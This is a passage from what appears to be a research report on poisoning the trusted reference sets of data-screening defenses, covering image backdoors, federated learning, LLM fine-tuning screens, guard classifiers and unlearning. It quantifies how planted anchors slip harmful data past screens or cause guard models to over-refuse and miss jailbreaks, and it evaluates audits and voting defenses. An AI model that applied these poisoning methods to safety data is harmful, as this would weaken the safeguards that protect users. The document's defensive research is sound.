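Local concentration may explain part of this. The poisoned images were a tiny share of the whole set, but they all had the same label, and that class had only 20 clean images. However, the protection doesn't seem to have come from those clean images, because attack success still fell to 0.03% when Wang and colleagues removed all 20 and added no poison. The planted images therefore probably worked by reteaching the model the link between trigger and label while the rest of the training weakened it, rather than by outnumbering clean examples of the class.

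The experiment can't fully separate these explanations. A backdoor with one target class needs poisoned images with that label, so images that repeat the attack are always concentrated in one class. The contamination test also covers only one attack and has no error bars, so the exact figures for one and two images may be unreliable.

### A detector that degraded slowly

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a detector that compares each new input with a set of trusted examples. The detector makes many small changes to a model's parameters and records how the loss on each example changes. If the losses on two examples rise and fall together, the model probably processes them by similar internal mechanisms. The detector flags an input if its loss correlates only weakly with the losses on the trusted examples.

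Keenan and colleagues tested three ways of combining the correlations. The first averages them over the whole trusted set. The second averages them within each class and uses the highest average. The third does the same as the second, but with a correlation measure that also responds to differences in scale. The researchers contaminated a trusted set of 2,500 small photographs and measured how well the detector caught images with a backdoor trigger.

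| Contamination of the trusted set | Plain average | Best class | Best class, scale-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| Same trigger, 1% | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Same trigger, 2% | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.951 |
| Same trigger, 5% | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| Different trigger, 5% | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

The figures are AUROC, which can make the decline look smaller than it is. For the best-class version, 5% contamination raised the chance that a random clean image looks more suspicious than a random triggered one from 0.3% to 12.2%. This version still did far better than the backdoor removers did with less contamination.

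Simple arithmetic explains most of this pattern. Suppose that clean inputs have an average correlation of $c$ with clean trusted examples, and triggered inputs have a lower one, $a$. Planted examples have a correlation of $s$ with triggered inputs and $a$ with clean inputs. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the trusted set, the difference between the average scores of clean and triggered inputs is

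$$(1-\varepsilon)(c-a)-\varepsilon(s-a).$$

With $c=0.3$, $a=0.1$ and $s=0.9$, the difference is 0.20 for a clean set, 0.15 at 5% contamination and zero at 20%. If the planted examples have a different trigger and $s$ is only 0.1, the difference at 5% is still 0.19. These correlations are invented, but they show why an average can still work with some contamination and why the planted examples have to resemble the attack to be effective.

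The result for the different trigger may be slightly too reassuring. The model had learned only one backdoor, so it presumably processed images with the other trigger much like slightly distorted ordinary photographs. A trigger the model had also learned would be a harder test.

The best-class version probably lost more because it averages over fewer images, so planted ones make up a larger share of the average. If all 125 planted images had the target-class label, they would make up about a third of that class, though only 5% of the whole set. The best-class version was also the most sensitive to strong random noise in the trusted images, a non-malicious flaw. The noise reduced its AUROC to 0.717, while the plain average stayed at 0.985.

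### Clean data that doesn't represent the task

Federated learning has a similar problem. Many clients train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a server, so a malicious client can send a harmful one. *FLTrust* (2020) gives the server a root dataset of 100 trusted examples. In each round, the server computes its own update from this dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches. It ignores updates that point the opposite way and rescales the rest so that none can dominate by size.

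The experiments made the root data unrepresentative by drawing more of it from one class, but they didn't poison it. The table gives the error rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the attack condition, a fifth of the clients were malicious.

| Share of root data from one class | Error without an attack | Error under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% |
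| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

On one set of handwritten digits, the weakness showed only under attack. With 80% of the root data from one digit, the error was 5% without an attack and 90% under the strongest one, the same as random guessing. Every root example was genuine and correctly labeled, so checking them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

*FLTrust* acknowledges that its method may not withstand a poisoned root dataset and suggests that employees could write and label a clean one. Later work has mostly kept the assumption that the root data is clean. *FoggyTrust* (2026) notes that this data must be representative as well as non-malicious, or the server may distrust honest clients whose data is merely different. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025)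 also assumes a trustworthy dataset on the server, and *Federated Art Chase* (2026) takes 1,000 root images from data it treats as clean.

Representative data matters in backdoor defense too. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that methods for removing backdoors performed much worse when their small clean set came from a different source than the training data. Han and colleagues found a similar effect in their detector, which compares each training image with a handful of verified clean and poisoned ones. It wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images from a training set of 50,000 when the verified clean images were spread evenly over the classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when the verified images were selected at random.

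An adversary could therefore damage a trusted set without adding anything that looks malicious. Replacing varied examples with acceptable but repetitive ones might be enough, much as using general safe examples made the push-pull method perform worse than no defense.

### Why some defenses fail so quickly

How a defense uses its trusted set seems to matter more than the size of the set. In an average over 2,500 examples, each has a weight of 0.04%, however closely it matches the attack. Training has no such limit, because a single example can change a model a great deal, especially if it restores something the model has already learned. GARD trains the model on each image in its trusted set ten times, including any planted ones. The number of planted samples may then matter more than their share of the set, as it did when about 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models of different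 sizes.

No experiment has isolated this factor, and the defenses above also differ in their models, attacks and measures of success. MW-Net uses the trusted set to guide training, yet it kept much of its benefit when 20% of that set was contaminated. The bad samples were random errors, which suggests that it also matters how closely bad samples resemble the attack. Only Keenan and colleagues compared this directly, using two different triggers with the same amount of contamination.

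Some methods let one reference sample dominate even without training on it. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 clean reference images per class to detect poisoned training images. It reconstructs each image's representation as a weighted mix of references from the same class, then looks for unexplained differences that many images share. Because it chooses new weights for every image, a planted reference with the trigger could receive a large weight whenever a poisoned image came up, and the reconstruction would then include the trigger. The sensitivity tests varied the number of references from 3 to 50 per class, but not the share that was clean.

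### From image backdoors to language-model screening

Researchers have mostly tested language-model defenses by contaminating the fine-tuning data while keeping the trusted examples clean. *Safety Anchor* (2026) uses eight dangerous requests as anchors, drawn at random from a pool of 24. As the harmful share of the fine-tuning data rose from 5% to 30%, the defended model's harmfulness score stayed between 5.4 and 6.5 out of 100, compared with 66.5 to 70.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. These results don't show what a bad anchor would do. A single bad request in the pool would have a one in three chance of being selected, and would then make up 12.5% of the anchors.

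*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) is closer to the push-pull method because it screens fine-tuning data with a safe and an unsafe reference set. It also depends on a third dataset of 110 harmless instructions with dangerous-sounding verbs, such as "kill time". The method uses the model's refusals of these instructions to choose which layer's representations to compare. Contaminating this third dataset could affect the screen even if both reference sets were clean.

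The push-pull method should be less fragile than GARD because it doesn't train the model on its anchors. It also computes embeddings before any fine-tuning, so there is normally no hidden backdoor for a planted anchor to restore. BDS does train on its safe examples, so it could be more sensitive to a few bad ones.

Harmful text is also more varied than images with a trigger. In a typical backdoor attack, all the triggered images share one pattern, so a single planted image can match all of them. A planted safe anchor about one kind of fraud would do little to protect harmful examples about weapons. An adversary might therefore need more anchors to protect a varied set of harmful examples, but perhaps only one or two for a narrow group.

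At 2% contamination, the functional-attribution detector averaged over 50 planted images, but a safe set of 50 would contain only one planted anchor, so the damage would depend more on which anchor it was.

The inspection results apply least directly to text anchors. Reviewers can read an openly harmful anchor, so it is more like a wrong label than an invisible change to an image. An anchor that is harmless on its own but close to harmful examples in the embedding space would be much harder to spot. No comparable study seems to have measured how often reviewers of text miss such anchors.

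Testing the push-pull method directly would take only about 19 hours of computing before evaluation, based on its published running times. This would cover five runs each with 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 planted anchors in a safe set of 50. Repeated runs would be necessary because random variation in the harmfulness score could easily hide the effect of one anchor.

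## Does poisoning the harmful set work as well as poisoning the safe set?

An adversary trying to get harmful examples past a screen that compares similarities usually needs far more poisoned samples if it targets the harmful set instead of the safe set. The harmful set is the better target for getting useful examples rejected, and it is often easier to reach because it tends to be public and to grow as new attacks appear. When a defense trains a model on harmful examples, a small share of poisoned ones can mislead it badly.

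### Diluting the harmful set

Consider again the screen that passes an example when its average similarity $a$ to the safe set is at least its average similarity $b$ to the harmful set. An adversary who can only reach the harmful set has to lower $b$. With most common kernels, the best they can do is plant irrelevant samples, which have a similarity of zero to the example. If these make up a share $\eta$ of the set, $b$ falls to $(1-\eta)b$, so halving it takes $\eta=50\%$. The example passes when

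$$\eta\ge 1-\frac{a}{b}.$$

The table compares this with planting near-copies of the example in the safe set, for $a=0.10$.

| Planted anchors needed | $b=0.30$ | $b=0.12$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set of 50 | 12 | 2 |
| Harmful set of 5,000 | 3,334 | 834 |

In the first case, one near-copy in the safe set raises $a$ by $0.9/50=0.018$, while one irrelevant sample in the harmful set lowers $b$ by $0.30/5{,}000=0.00006$. The first change is 300 times as large as the second. The sizes of the sets account for a factor of 100. The remaining factor of three ($0.9/0.30$) arises because dilution can only reduce the existing similarity, which is only 0.30.

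An adversary who can choose which anchors to replace does better. If enough anchors in the harmful set have a similarity of 0.8 to the example, replacing 125 of them works when $b=0.12$, and replacing 1,250 works when $b=0.30$. Replacing anchors still requires editing access to the set, which someone who only contributes to a public dataset doesn't have.

### Contaminating both sets

Poisoning the safe set makes dilution much cheaper. If near-copies of the example make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the safe set, the example passes when

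$$(1-\eta)\,b\le a+\varepsilon(1-a).$$

With $a=0.10$, $b=0.30$ and $\varepsilon=10\%$, the right-hand side is 0.19, so the example passes once $\eta$ reaches about 37%.

| Planted safe anchors (of 50) | Irrelevant harmful anchors needed (of 5,000) | $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,334 | 67% |
| 1 | 3,034 | 61% |
| 5 | 1,834 | 37% |
| 10 | 334 | 7% |
| 11 | 34 | 0.7% |
| 12 | 0 | 0% |

An adversary with access to both sets would therefore concentrate on the safe one and use the harmful set to make up a small shortfall. Accidental labelling errors could make up that shortfall instead. Suppose $b$ would be 0.30 with perfect labels, but 7% of the harmful set is mislabelled, irrelevant text, roughly the error rate that Zhu and colleagues estimated for BeaverTails. Then $b$ is 0.279, and the adversary needs 10 planted safe anchors instead of 12. If $b$ would be 0.12 with perfect labels, the same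 error rate reduces the number needed from two to one.

### Getting useful examples rejected

Planting ordinary task examples in the harmful set has the opposite aim. If the planted anchors are near-copies of a useful example, the screen rejects that example when

$$\eta>\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

For a useful example with $a=0.30$ and $b=0.10$, the attacker must plant 1,112 of the 5,000 anchors (22%). For one with $a=0.12$, the attacker needs 112 (2.2%). Getting a harmful example through by poisoning the safe set requires the same shares.

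The planted anchors have to resemble their target more closely than the safe anchors do. If an adversary plants a random sample of the task, the sample's average similarity to a useful example is also about $a$, so the gap between $a$ and $b$ shrinks to $(1-\eta)(a-b)$ but doesn't change sign. An adversary would do better to plant many examples of one narrow, useful kind.

A harmful set can cause false rejections even when nobody has tampered with it. In *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, the push away from the harmful set, used alone, gave a low weight to a harmless description of Dateline NBC, a television programme that reports on crime and disasters. Adding the pull toward the safe set corrected the mistake, so a good safe set may also limit the damage from task examples planted in the harmful set.

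### The spam-filter experiments

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this kind of attack on email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate. Their adversary could add messages only to the spam class, much like someone who can tamper with only the harmful set.

The spam filter's training set began with 10,000 messages, half of them spam. After the addition of 101 messages that contained tens of thousands of common words, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages. Its handling of spam barely changed.

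SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it appears in the two classes. Before some smoothing, the score is

$$\frac{\text{share of spam with the word}}{\text{share of spam with the word}+\text{share of legitimate mail with the word}}.$$

A word that appears in 10 of 5,000 legitimate messages and 2 of 5,000 spam messages has a score of 0.17, which suggests legitimate mail. After the attack, it appears in 103 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.91. A word that appears in 1,000 messages of each class would move only from 0.50 to 0.52. The planted messages thus affected rare words most, because they outnumbered the genuine messages containing those words.

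The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the planted messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many words as the entire original dataset. Using long messages this way wouldn't work against a transport or MMD screen, which gives every anchor the same mass regardless of text length.

A second attack targeted single messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the adversary could guess 30% of the words in the target, and added 300 messages to a training set of 5,000. The added messages changed the filter's decision on 60% of 20 targets. With 100 added messages and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

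They also noted that an adversary who could add messages to the legitimate class might have more powerful ways to get spam into the inbox. That fits the arithmetic for reference sets, where it is better to poison the class that the adversary wants the target to join. A follow-up, *Misleading Learners* (Nelson and colleagues, 2009), demonstrated an attack that got spam into the inbox.

### Guard models that refuse harmless prompts

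*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a defense that AI companies now use. Rapid Response, part of Anthropic's safeguards, updates a classifier whenever someone finds a new jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety measures. A language model writes variants of the jailbreak, and the classifier trains on them as harmful examples. Attackers therefore supply some of the material for the classifier's harmful class.

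The researchers trained Llama Guard 4 on 3,000 such variants and 3,000 ordinary prompts. Poisoning 1% of this data took only 18 jailbreaks. All the poisoned samples were in the harmful half, so $\eta$ was 2%. Before the attack, the classifier flagged almost no harmless test questions. After an attack targeting the multiple-choice format, it flagged every multiple-choice question. Attacks on five academic subjects made it flag an average of 78% of questions on the targeted subject and 5% of questions on others. A broader attack made it flag up to 88% of ordinary prompts.

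In the similarity screen, planted anchors that make up 2% of the harmful set can't raise $b$ by more than 0.02. A trained classifier has no such limit, because it can learn that a format or subject is itself a sign of harm.

Poisoning only the harmful class also made the classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks containing a feature the attackers chose. This is the clearest evidence that the harmful set is no less important to protect than the safe set.

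A larger harmful set may not protect a trained classifier much either. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that in safety fine-tuning, as in pretraining, the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data.

Models differ a lot in how easily they learn to refuse too much. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 10 harmless requests paired with refusals. GPT-3.5 then refused 57.4% of harmless prompts, while GPT-4o refused 2.3%. Both are old models, and the poison was in the fine-tuning data itself.

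### Malicious requests to forget

Machine unlearning updates a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, called the forget set. Like a harmful set, a forget set contains examples the model should move away from, and the person requesting the unlearning often supplies it.

In *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (2025), Ren, Dai and colleagues submitted forget sets in which some common words, such as "please", appeared more often than usual. The models learned to act ignorant when a question contained those words. In one test with Llama 3.1, a score for how much of the correct answer the model reproduced fell from 0.683 to 0.160 on questions with the words. It stayed above 0.70 on other questions, so a provider that tested only those would not have noticed the problem.

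They also propose fixing this by training the model to answer ordinary questions normally even when forget-set text appears beside them. This brought Llama's score back to 0.684. Mistral, another open model, recovered only from 0.056 to 0.216, below its score of 0.405 without an attack.

Image classifiers can be even more fragile. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearn and Burn*, altered between 10 and 100 images in each forget set so slightly that they still looked genuine. In the worst cases, accuracy after unlearning fell to 3.6% on CIFAR-10, where random guessing would score 10%, and to 0.4% on ImageNet, a dataset with many more classes. The adversary in these tests had full access to the model. Forgetting unaltered images could also do harm. Among many random sets of ten training images, the worst gave an error of 30.9% on the remaining training data, compared with 3.8% for a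 normal set.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes an attack on a target that never appears in any unlearning request. The attack needs no earlier access to the training data. Unlearning can also do damage by accident. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports that unlearned models misbehave when ordinary questions contain words from the forget set.

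*From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) argues that externally supplied forget sets are hard to vet, and proposes that users identify what they want forgotten without supplying the text. Providers could do the same for harmful sets by accepting reports of new attacks and writing the anchor examples themselves. However, the *Rapid Poison* results show that having a model write the examples from a malicious report does not prevent poisoning.

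The unlearning and guard-training results probably overstate how vulnerable the push-pull method's harmful set is to poisoning, because both of those approaches train a model on the negative examples and the push-pull method does not.

### Gaps in coverage

A missing anchor has much the same effect as one that an adversary removed. Suppose that 100 of 5,000 harmful anchors describe one kind of fraud and have a similarity of 0.8 to a new example of it, while the other 4,900 have a similarity of 0.09. Then

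$$b=0.02\times 0.8+0.98\times 0.09\approx 0.104,$$

and the screen rejects the example if $a=0.10$. If the provider had never collected any examples of that fraud and had filled the places with more of the other anchors, $b$ would be 0.09 and the example would pass.

A larger sample of anchors fills only some gaps. If a topic makes up 0.1% of the source, a random sample of 500 anchors misses it 61% of the time, and one of 5,000 misses it less than 1% of the time. But no sample contains attacks newer than its source, and the push-pull paper gives multilingual jailbreaks and cipher-based attacks as examples.

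An adversary who knows which public dataset a provider uses can look for such gaps without altering the set. This is probably easier than planting hundreds of anchors, and an audit of the existing anchors would find no tampering.

### Is the safe set the weaker point?

The published ablations of the push-pull method suggest that poisoning the harmful set works less well than poisoning the safe set. The method failed with a general safe set but worked nearly as well with a different harmful set, or with none. Dilution that only made the harmful set useless might therefore do little damage.

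But the examples in the replacement harmful set were still harmful, so the experiment showed only that the method works with a different sample of harmful text. Nobody has published a test with ordinary task examples planted in the harmful set. Those examples could make the push away from the harmful set counterproductive, not just useless, because it would then work against the pull toward the safe set.

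The comparison also depends on whether the adversary is limited to a number of samples or to a share of each source. An adversary who can plant only a few samples has far more effect by poisoning a safe set of 50 than by poisoning the harmful set. For one who controls the same share of both sources, set size makes no difference on average. Planting near-copies of a harmful example in the safe set is then about as effective as planting near-copies of a useful example in the harmful set, though the two attacks have opposite aims.

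The harmful set is easier for an attacker to access than the safe set. The 112 planted anchors that would cause a borderline useful example to be rejected could easily go unnoticed among 5,000, especially if hundreds of the others are already mislabelled. If all customers share the set, those anchors would also affect similar examples in every dataset the provider screens.

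## How can a defender check a reference set and limit the damage?

A provider can read every anchor in a safe set of 50, so the main danger is a bad anchor that looks harmless to the reader. Reading all 5,000 anchors in a harmful set is usually impractical, but a random audit of a few hundred gives an estimated upper limit on the share of bad anchors, and the provider can use the results to correct its comparisons. If bad anchors may remain, the provider can divide the set into groups that vote, so that a few bad anchors can't decide the outcome.

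### What an audit can prove

Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of a large reference set is bad. If the provider checks $n$ anchors at random, the chance that all of them are clean is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This chance falls below 5% when

$$\varepsilon>1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A provider that finds no bad anchors can therefore be 95% confident that contamination is below about $3/n$. The table gives the corresponding 95% limits for audits that find one or two.

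| Anchors audited | None bad | One bad | Two bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

These limits hold for any adversary, as long as the provider chooses the sample at random after the set is final, but they are loose for small audits. If the provider checks 50 of 5,000 anchors and finds them all clean, the limit still allows about 290 bad anchors in the set.

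Sampling makes little sense for a safe set of 50, where one planted anchor is 2% of the total. Reading all 50 removes the sampling error, but the reader can still make mistakes. If a reader misses a fifth of bad anchors, one planted anchor has a 20% chance of surviving. A second reader would reduce this to 4% if the two readers' mistakes were unrelated, but that is unlikely when an adversary designed the anchor to look harmless.

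A random audit is also weaker if auditors miss some of the bad anchors they read. If they miss a share $m$, the limit rises to about $3/(n(1-m))$. For an audit of 300 anchors, the limit is 1.25% if they miss 20% of the bad anchors and about 7% if they miss 86%, which is roughly how often professional inspectors missed subtle changes to images.

Auditors also have to check that each anchor in a safe set belongs to the customer's task. Most of the BeaverTails examples in the general safe set would presumably have passed a check for harmful content, but that set made the push-pull method worse than no defense.

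In a large harmful set, ordinary labelling errors can hide an attack. An audit of 300 examples would find about 7 of the 112 planted anchors that get a borderline useful example rejected. It would also find about 21 ordinary errors if the set has the error rate estimated for BeaverTails. That number varies by about 4 between audits, so a total of 28 wouldn't be alarming. Auditors should also check what the errors have in common, because seven mislabelled examples of the same narrow task would be alarming.

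### Correcting a comparison with a small audit

The provider can also use an audit to correct for bad anchors that nobody has found. *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (Gligić and Farahi, 2026) proposes contamination-corrected MMD, which needs a rough automatic score for every item in the contaminated set and exact labels for a small random sample of it.

Let $g_j$ be the score of anchor $j$, between 0 for bad and 1 for genuine, and let $I_j$ be its true label, 0 or 1. For each of the $m$ audited anchors, the provider can calculate the residual $I_j-g_j$, the error in the score. The estimated number of genuine anchors in a set of $N$ is then

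$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j+\frac{N}{m}\sum_{j\ \text{audited}}(I_j-g_j).$$

Suppose the scores for 5,000 anchors add up to 4,650, which suggests that 7% are bad. If the residuals in an audit of 500 of them add up to −15, the correction for the full set is ten times that, or −150. The new estimate is 4,500 genuine anchors, or 10% bad.

To correct an average similarity, the provider multiplies every term in both sums by the anchor's similarity to the example, then divides by the estimated number of genuine anchors. The MMD also requires similarities between pairs within the contaminated set, and Gligić and Farahi correct those with products of residuals.

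The scores don't have to be calibrated, so a score of 0.9 doesn't have to mean a 90% chance of being genuine. However bad the scores are, the scaled residuals equal the total error in the scores when averaged over all the random audits the provider might have drawn. The corrected sums are therefore right on average, and poor scores only make the correction noisier. Dividing one corrected sum by another adds a small bias, which shrinks as the audit grows.

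In 200 runs of one experiment, Gligić and Farahi fitted a line to data with clusters of outliers. The scores were weak, with an AUROC of 0.66 where chance is 0.5. The corrected method's estimates of the slope and intercept were off by 0.110 on average, compared with 0.169 using only the audited points, 0.259 with ordinary MMD, and 1.449 with ordinary least squares.

They also trained an image generator on 10,000 images, 60% of them from the wrong collection, after auditing 1,000. The squared MMD between the generated images and clean ones was 21 times lower with the correction than without it. The correction beat training on the audited images alone when contamination was 50% or less, but not when it was higher.

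A test on concrete strength is closer to the problem of planted anchors, because the bad samples weren't outliers. They came from younger, weaker concrete with much the same ingredients. When half the data was bad, the correction reduced squared prediction error by 34% compared with the next-best method that used all the data.

The same arithmetic could undo the attack in which 112 planted anchors raise the useful example's average similarity to the harmful set from 0.10 to just over 0.12. Even if the automatic scores rate all 112 as genuine, a random audit of 500 would find about 11 of them, and the correction would bring the average back to about 0.10, give or take 0.006.

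The method assumes that one of the two samples is clean and that the audit labels are correct. Correct labels are harder for a provider to ensure. If the auditors and the automatic scores both accept a planted anchor, its residual is zero and the correction ignores it. When correcting its harmful set, a provider could use the customer's submission as the clean sample, because it wants to measure the submission as it is. But comparing the harmful set with a poisoned safe set would still give a wrong answer. Gligić and Farahi list adversarial contamination and high-dimensional data among the cases they haven't tested properly.

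Once an audit has found a few bad anchors, the provider can search for others like them. Han and colleagues tested such a search on small photographs, starting from 20 verified clean images and 2 verified poisoned ones. Against three attacks that use no trigger, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and removed no more than 2% of the training set. It worked less well against backdoors, leaving attack success rates between 13% and 46%. An adversary might also evade the search by making the planted samples less alike, which Han and colleagues didn't test.

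### Finding a clean subset

Sometimes a provider has a large pool of candidate anchors and only needs a small clean set from it. Meta-Sift, the algorithm of Zeng and colleagues, relies on the fact that a model trained only on clean data usually predicts poisoned data badly. It looks for the split of the dataset $D$ that makes this effect as strong as possible:

$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{z\,\in\,D\setminus B}\ell(\theta(B);z)\quad\text{with}\quad |B|\ge\tfrac12|D|,$$

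where $\theta(B)$ is a model trained on the part $B$ and $\ell$ is its loss on an example. If poisoned samples are a minority, the best $B$ should be mostly clean. Wasserstein Filtering also looks for a subset that differs from the rest, but it measures the difference by transport distance, not by prediction loss.

Testing every split of the data is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1. A small network calculates the weight from the example's loss, and the algorithm alternates between training this network and the main model during a single pass through the data. It does this five times from different random starts, scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred copies of each image, and averages the weights. The images with the highest average weights in each class become the clean subset.

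Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against 12 attacks, some of which poisoned a third of the target class. For each attack, they used it to select 1,000 images from a set of 50,000 small photographs, and none of the selected images was poisoned. I-BAU, one of the defenses that had failed with a contaminated trusted set, reduced attack success to 10.65% with these images, slightly lower than the 12.58% with randomly chosen clean ones.

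The selection is reliable for only about 5% of the data across the datasets and attacks that Han and colleagues tested. If the method works as well for text, which nobody has shown, a provider that wanted 50 safe anchors would need about 1,000 candidates. The method is also much better at picking clean images than at finding all the poisoned ones. When Han and colleagues instead used its ranking to discard the 1,000 most suspicious images, they removed at most 105 of the 500 poisoned ones on average.

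Meta-Sift can't detect poisoned samples that don't shift the distribution. Suppose an adversary plants a genuine, well-written task example because its embedding lies close to those of some harmful examples. A model trained on the other task examples would predict it well, so it would get a high weight. Genuine but unusual examples, such as the two Welsh anchors in a customer-service set, could get low weights because the model predicts them badly.

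Zeng and colleagues tested two attacks designed to fool Meta-Sift. One altered poisoned images to lower a clean model's loss on them, and the other altered them to raise the weights that trained copies of Meta-Sift gave them. The top 1,000 images were clean in both tests. But the poisoned images still had to work as an attack on a classifier, which limited how ordinary they could be, whereas an anchor only needs the right embedding.

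Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, prove that any effective attack that plants a trigger in labelled data must leave a statistical trace. The proof shows only that a test can do better than guessing, and it requires a data source that was clean at some earlier time. This requirement is one reason for a provider to keep old versions of its reference sets.

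### Partition and vote

Even without finding the bad anchors, a provider can limit how many decisions they change. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide a training set into separate groups, train a classifier on each group and combine the classifiers' predictions by vote, so a bad sample can affect only its own group's vote.

A screen could do the same with its safe set. Suppose a provider divides 50 anchors into ten groups of five and runs the screen once with each group, and the vote on an example is 9 to 1. Three bad anchors can change at most three votes, which would still leave a 6 to 4 majority, but a fourth could produce a tie. So if at most three anchors are bad, a clean set would have given the same verdict, regardless of what the bad anchors look like or where they lie.

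If the provider discards examples on a tie, it takes five bad anchors to overturn a 9-to-1 vote to discard, but only four to overturn a 9-to-1 vote to keep. The rule therefore protects slightly better against attacks that let harmful examples through than against attacks that remove useful ones.

The guarantee depends on how the provider forms the groups. Levine and Feizi assign each sample using a hash function, which computes a number from the sample's content, so adding one sample never moves another. Replacing a sample then counts as two changes, because the old one may leave one group and the new one may join another. The 9-to-1 verdict would survive only one replacement. A provider with exactly 50 places can avoid this by assigning each place to a group in advance. The provider also has to fix the random choices in the push-pull method, such as its batches, because the proof requires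 each group to always produce the same verdict from the same anchors.

Small groups lead to worse decisions, as the table shows for Levine and Feizi's tests on 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of samples that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still predicted correctly.

| Groups | Accuracy of one group | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
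|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None, since the vote was right on fewer than half |

The loss was much smaller when the adversary could change only labels, because every group could then safely share image features learned from the whole dataset. The vote was 89% accurate even with 1,000 groups. The push-pull method resembles this case because its embeddings come from a model that the anchors can't change. Its safe set worked nearly as well with 10 anchors as with 50, so five groups of ten seems a cautious choice. If all five groups agreed, two bad anchors couldn't change the result. Learning the weights five times would take about 55 minutes instead of 11.

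Voting and median-of-means, which applies the same idea to averages, help least in close cases. Suppose a harmful example's similarity to clean safe anchors averages 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If its average similarity to the harmful set is 0.30, all ten groups of five anchors will almost always vote to discard it, and four bad anchors would not be enough to change the result. If that average is 0.12, each group votes to keep the example about a third of the time. A typical vote would then be 7 to 3 for discarding, and two bad anchors could change the result, or three if ties mean discarding.

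There may not be much room to improve on partition and vote. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $n$ clean samples to get a prediction right, no defense with $N$ samples can tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones. Partition and vote comes within a constant factor of that limit. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by reusing each sample in several groups. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the approach to text and calculates how many poisoned examples it would take to make a model produce a particular harmful phrase.

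### Learning from a few verified examples

Voting can't help when half or more of the data is bad, because the bad samples could then be the consistent majority. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies how a small amount of verified data can help in that case, which it calls semi-verified learning. An algorithm first applies list-decodable learning to the untrusted data to get a short list of possible answers, then uses the verified examples to choose one.

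Suppose a reference set contains the values 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 101.3, 101.5 and 101.8. A single verified value of 1.6 shows that the lower group is genuine. That one value wouldn't be enough to estimate the centre accurately, but it is enough to choose between 1.5 and 101.5. Similarly, a provider with thousands of unverified candidate anchors and ten verified ones could use the unverified anchors to find possible groups and the verified ones to choose among them.

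According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025), choosing the right answer from a list of candidates can take far fewer verified examples than the data has dimensions, which matters for embeddings with thousands of dimensions. But earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, so the final answer was inaccurate too. The approach also works poorly when two candidates are close together, because a few verified examples can't reliably separate them. This is likely when an adversary has planted anchors among genuine ones.

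### Independent sources and leave-one-out checks

An adversary who controls one supplier may be able to plant any number of anchors, and randomly chosen groups would all contain some of them. If the provider instead makes one group per supplier, the adversary controls only one vote. With five suppliers, completely corrupting any one of them cannot change which side wins a 4-to-1 vote.

This works only if the suppliers are independent. Two public collections may have copied prompts from the same older dataset, as BeaverTails did for its test set, so a sample planted in that dataset could reach both. For a safe set, a provider might use one group of samples from the customer, one written by the provider's own employees, and one from licensed data on the same task. Each group still has to fit the task, or its votes will be mostly noise.

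A provider can also remove one anchor at a time, run the screen again and see which decisions change. This takes almost no computing with the similarity screen. Suppose a safe set of 50 contains two near-copies of a harmful example, which have raised the example's average similarity to the set from 0.10 to 0.136, above the 0.12 needed to pass. Removing either copy lowers the average to 0.118 and reverses the decision, so the provider knows which anchors to read again. The push-pull method would need 50 extra runs, or about nine hours.

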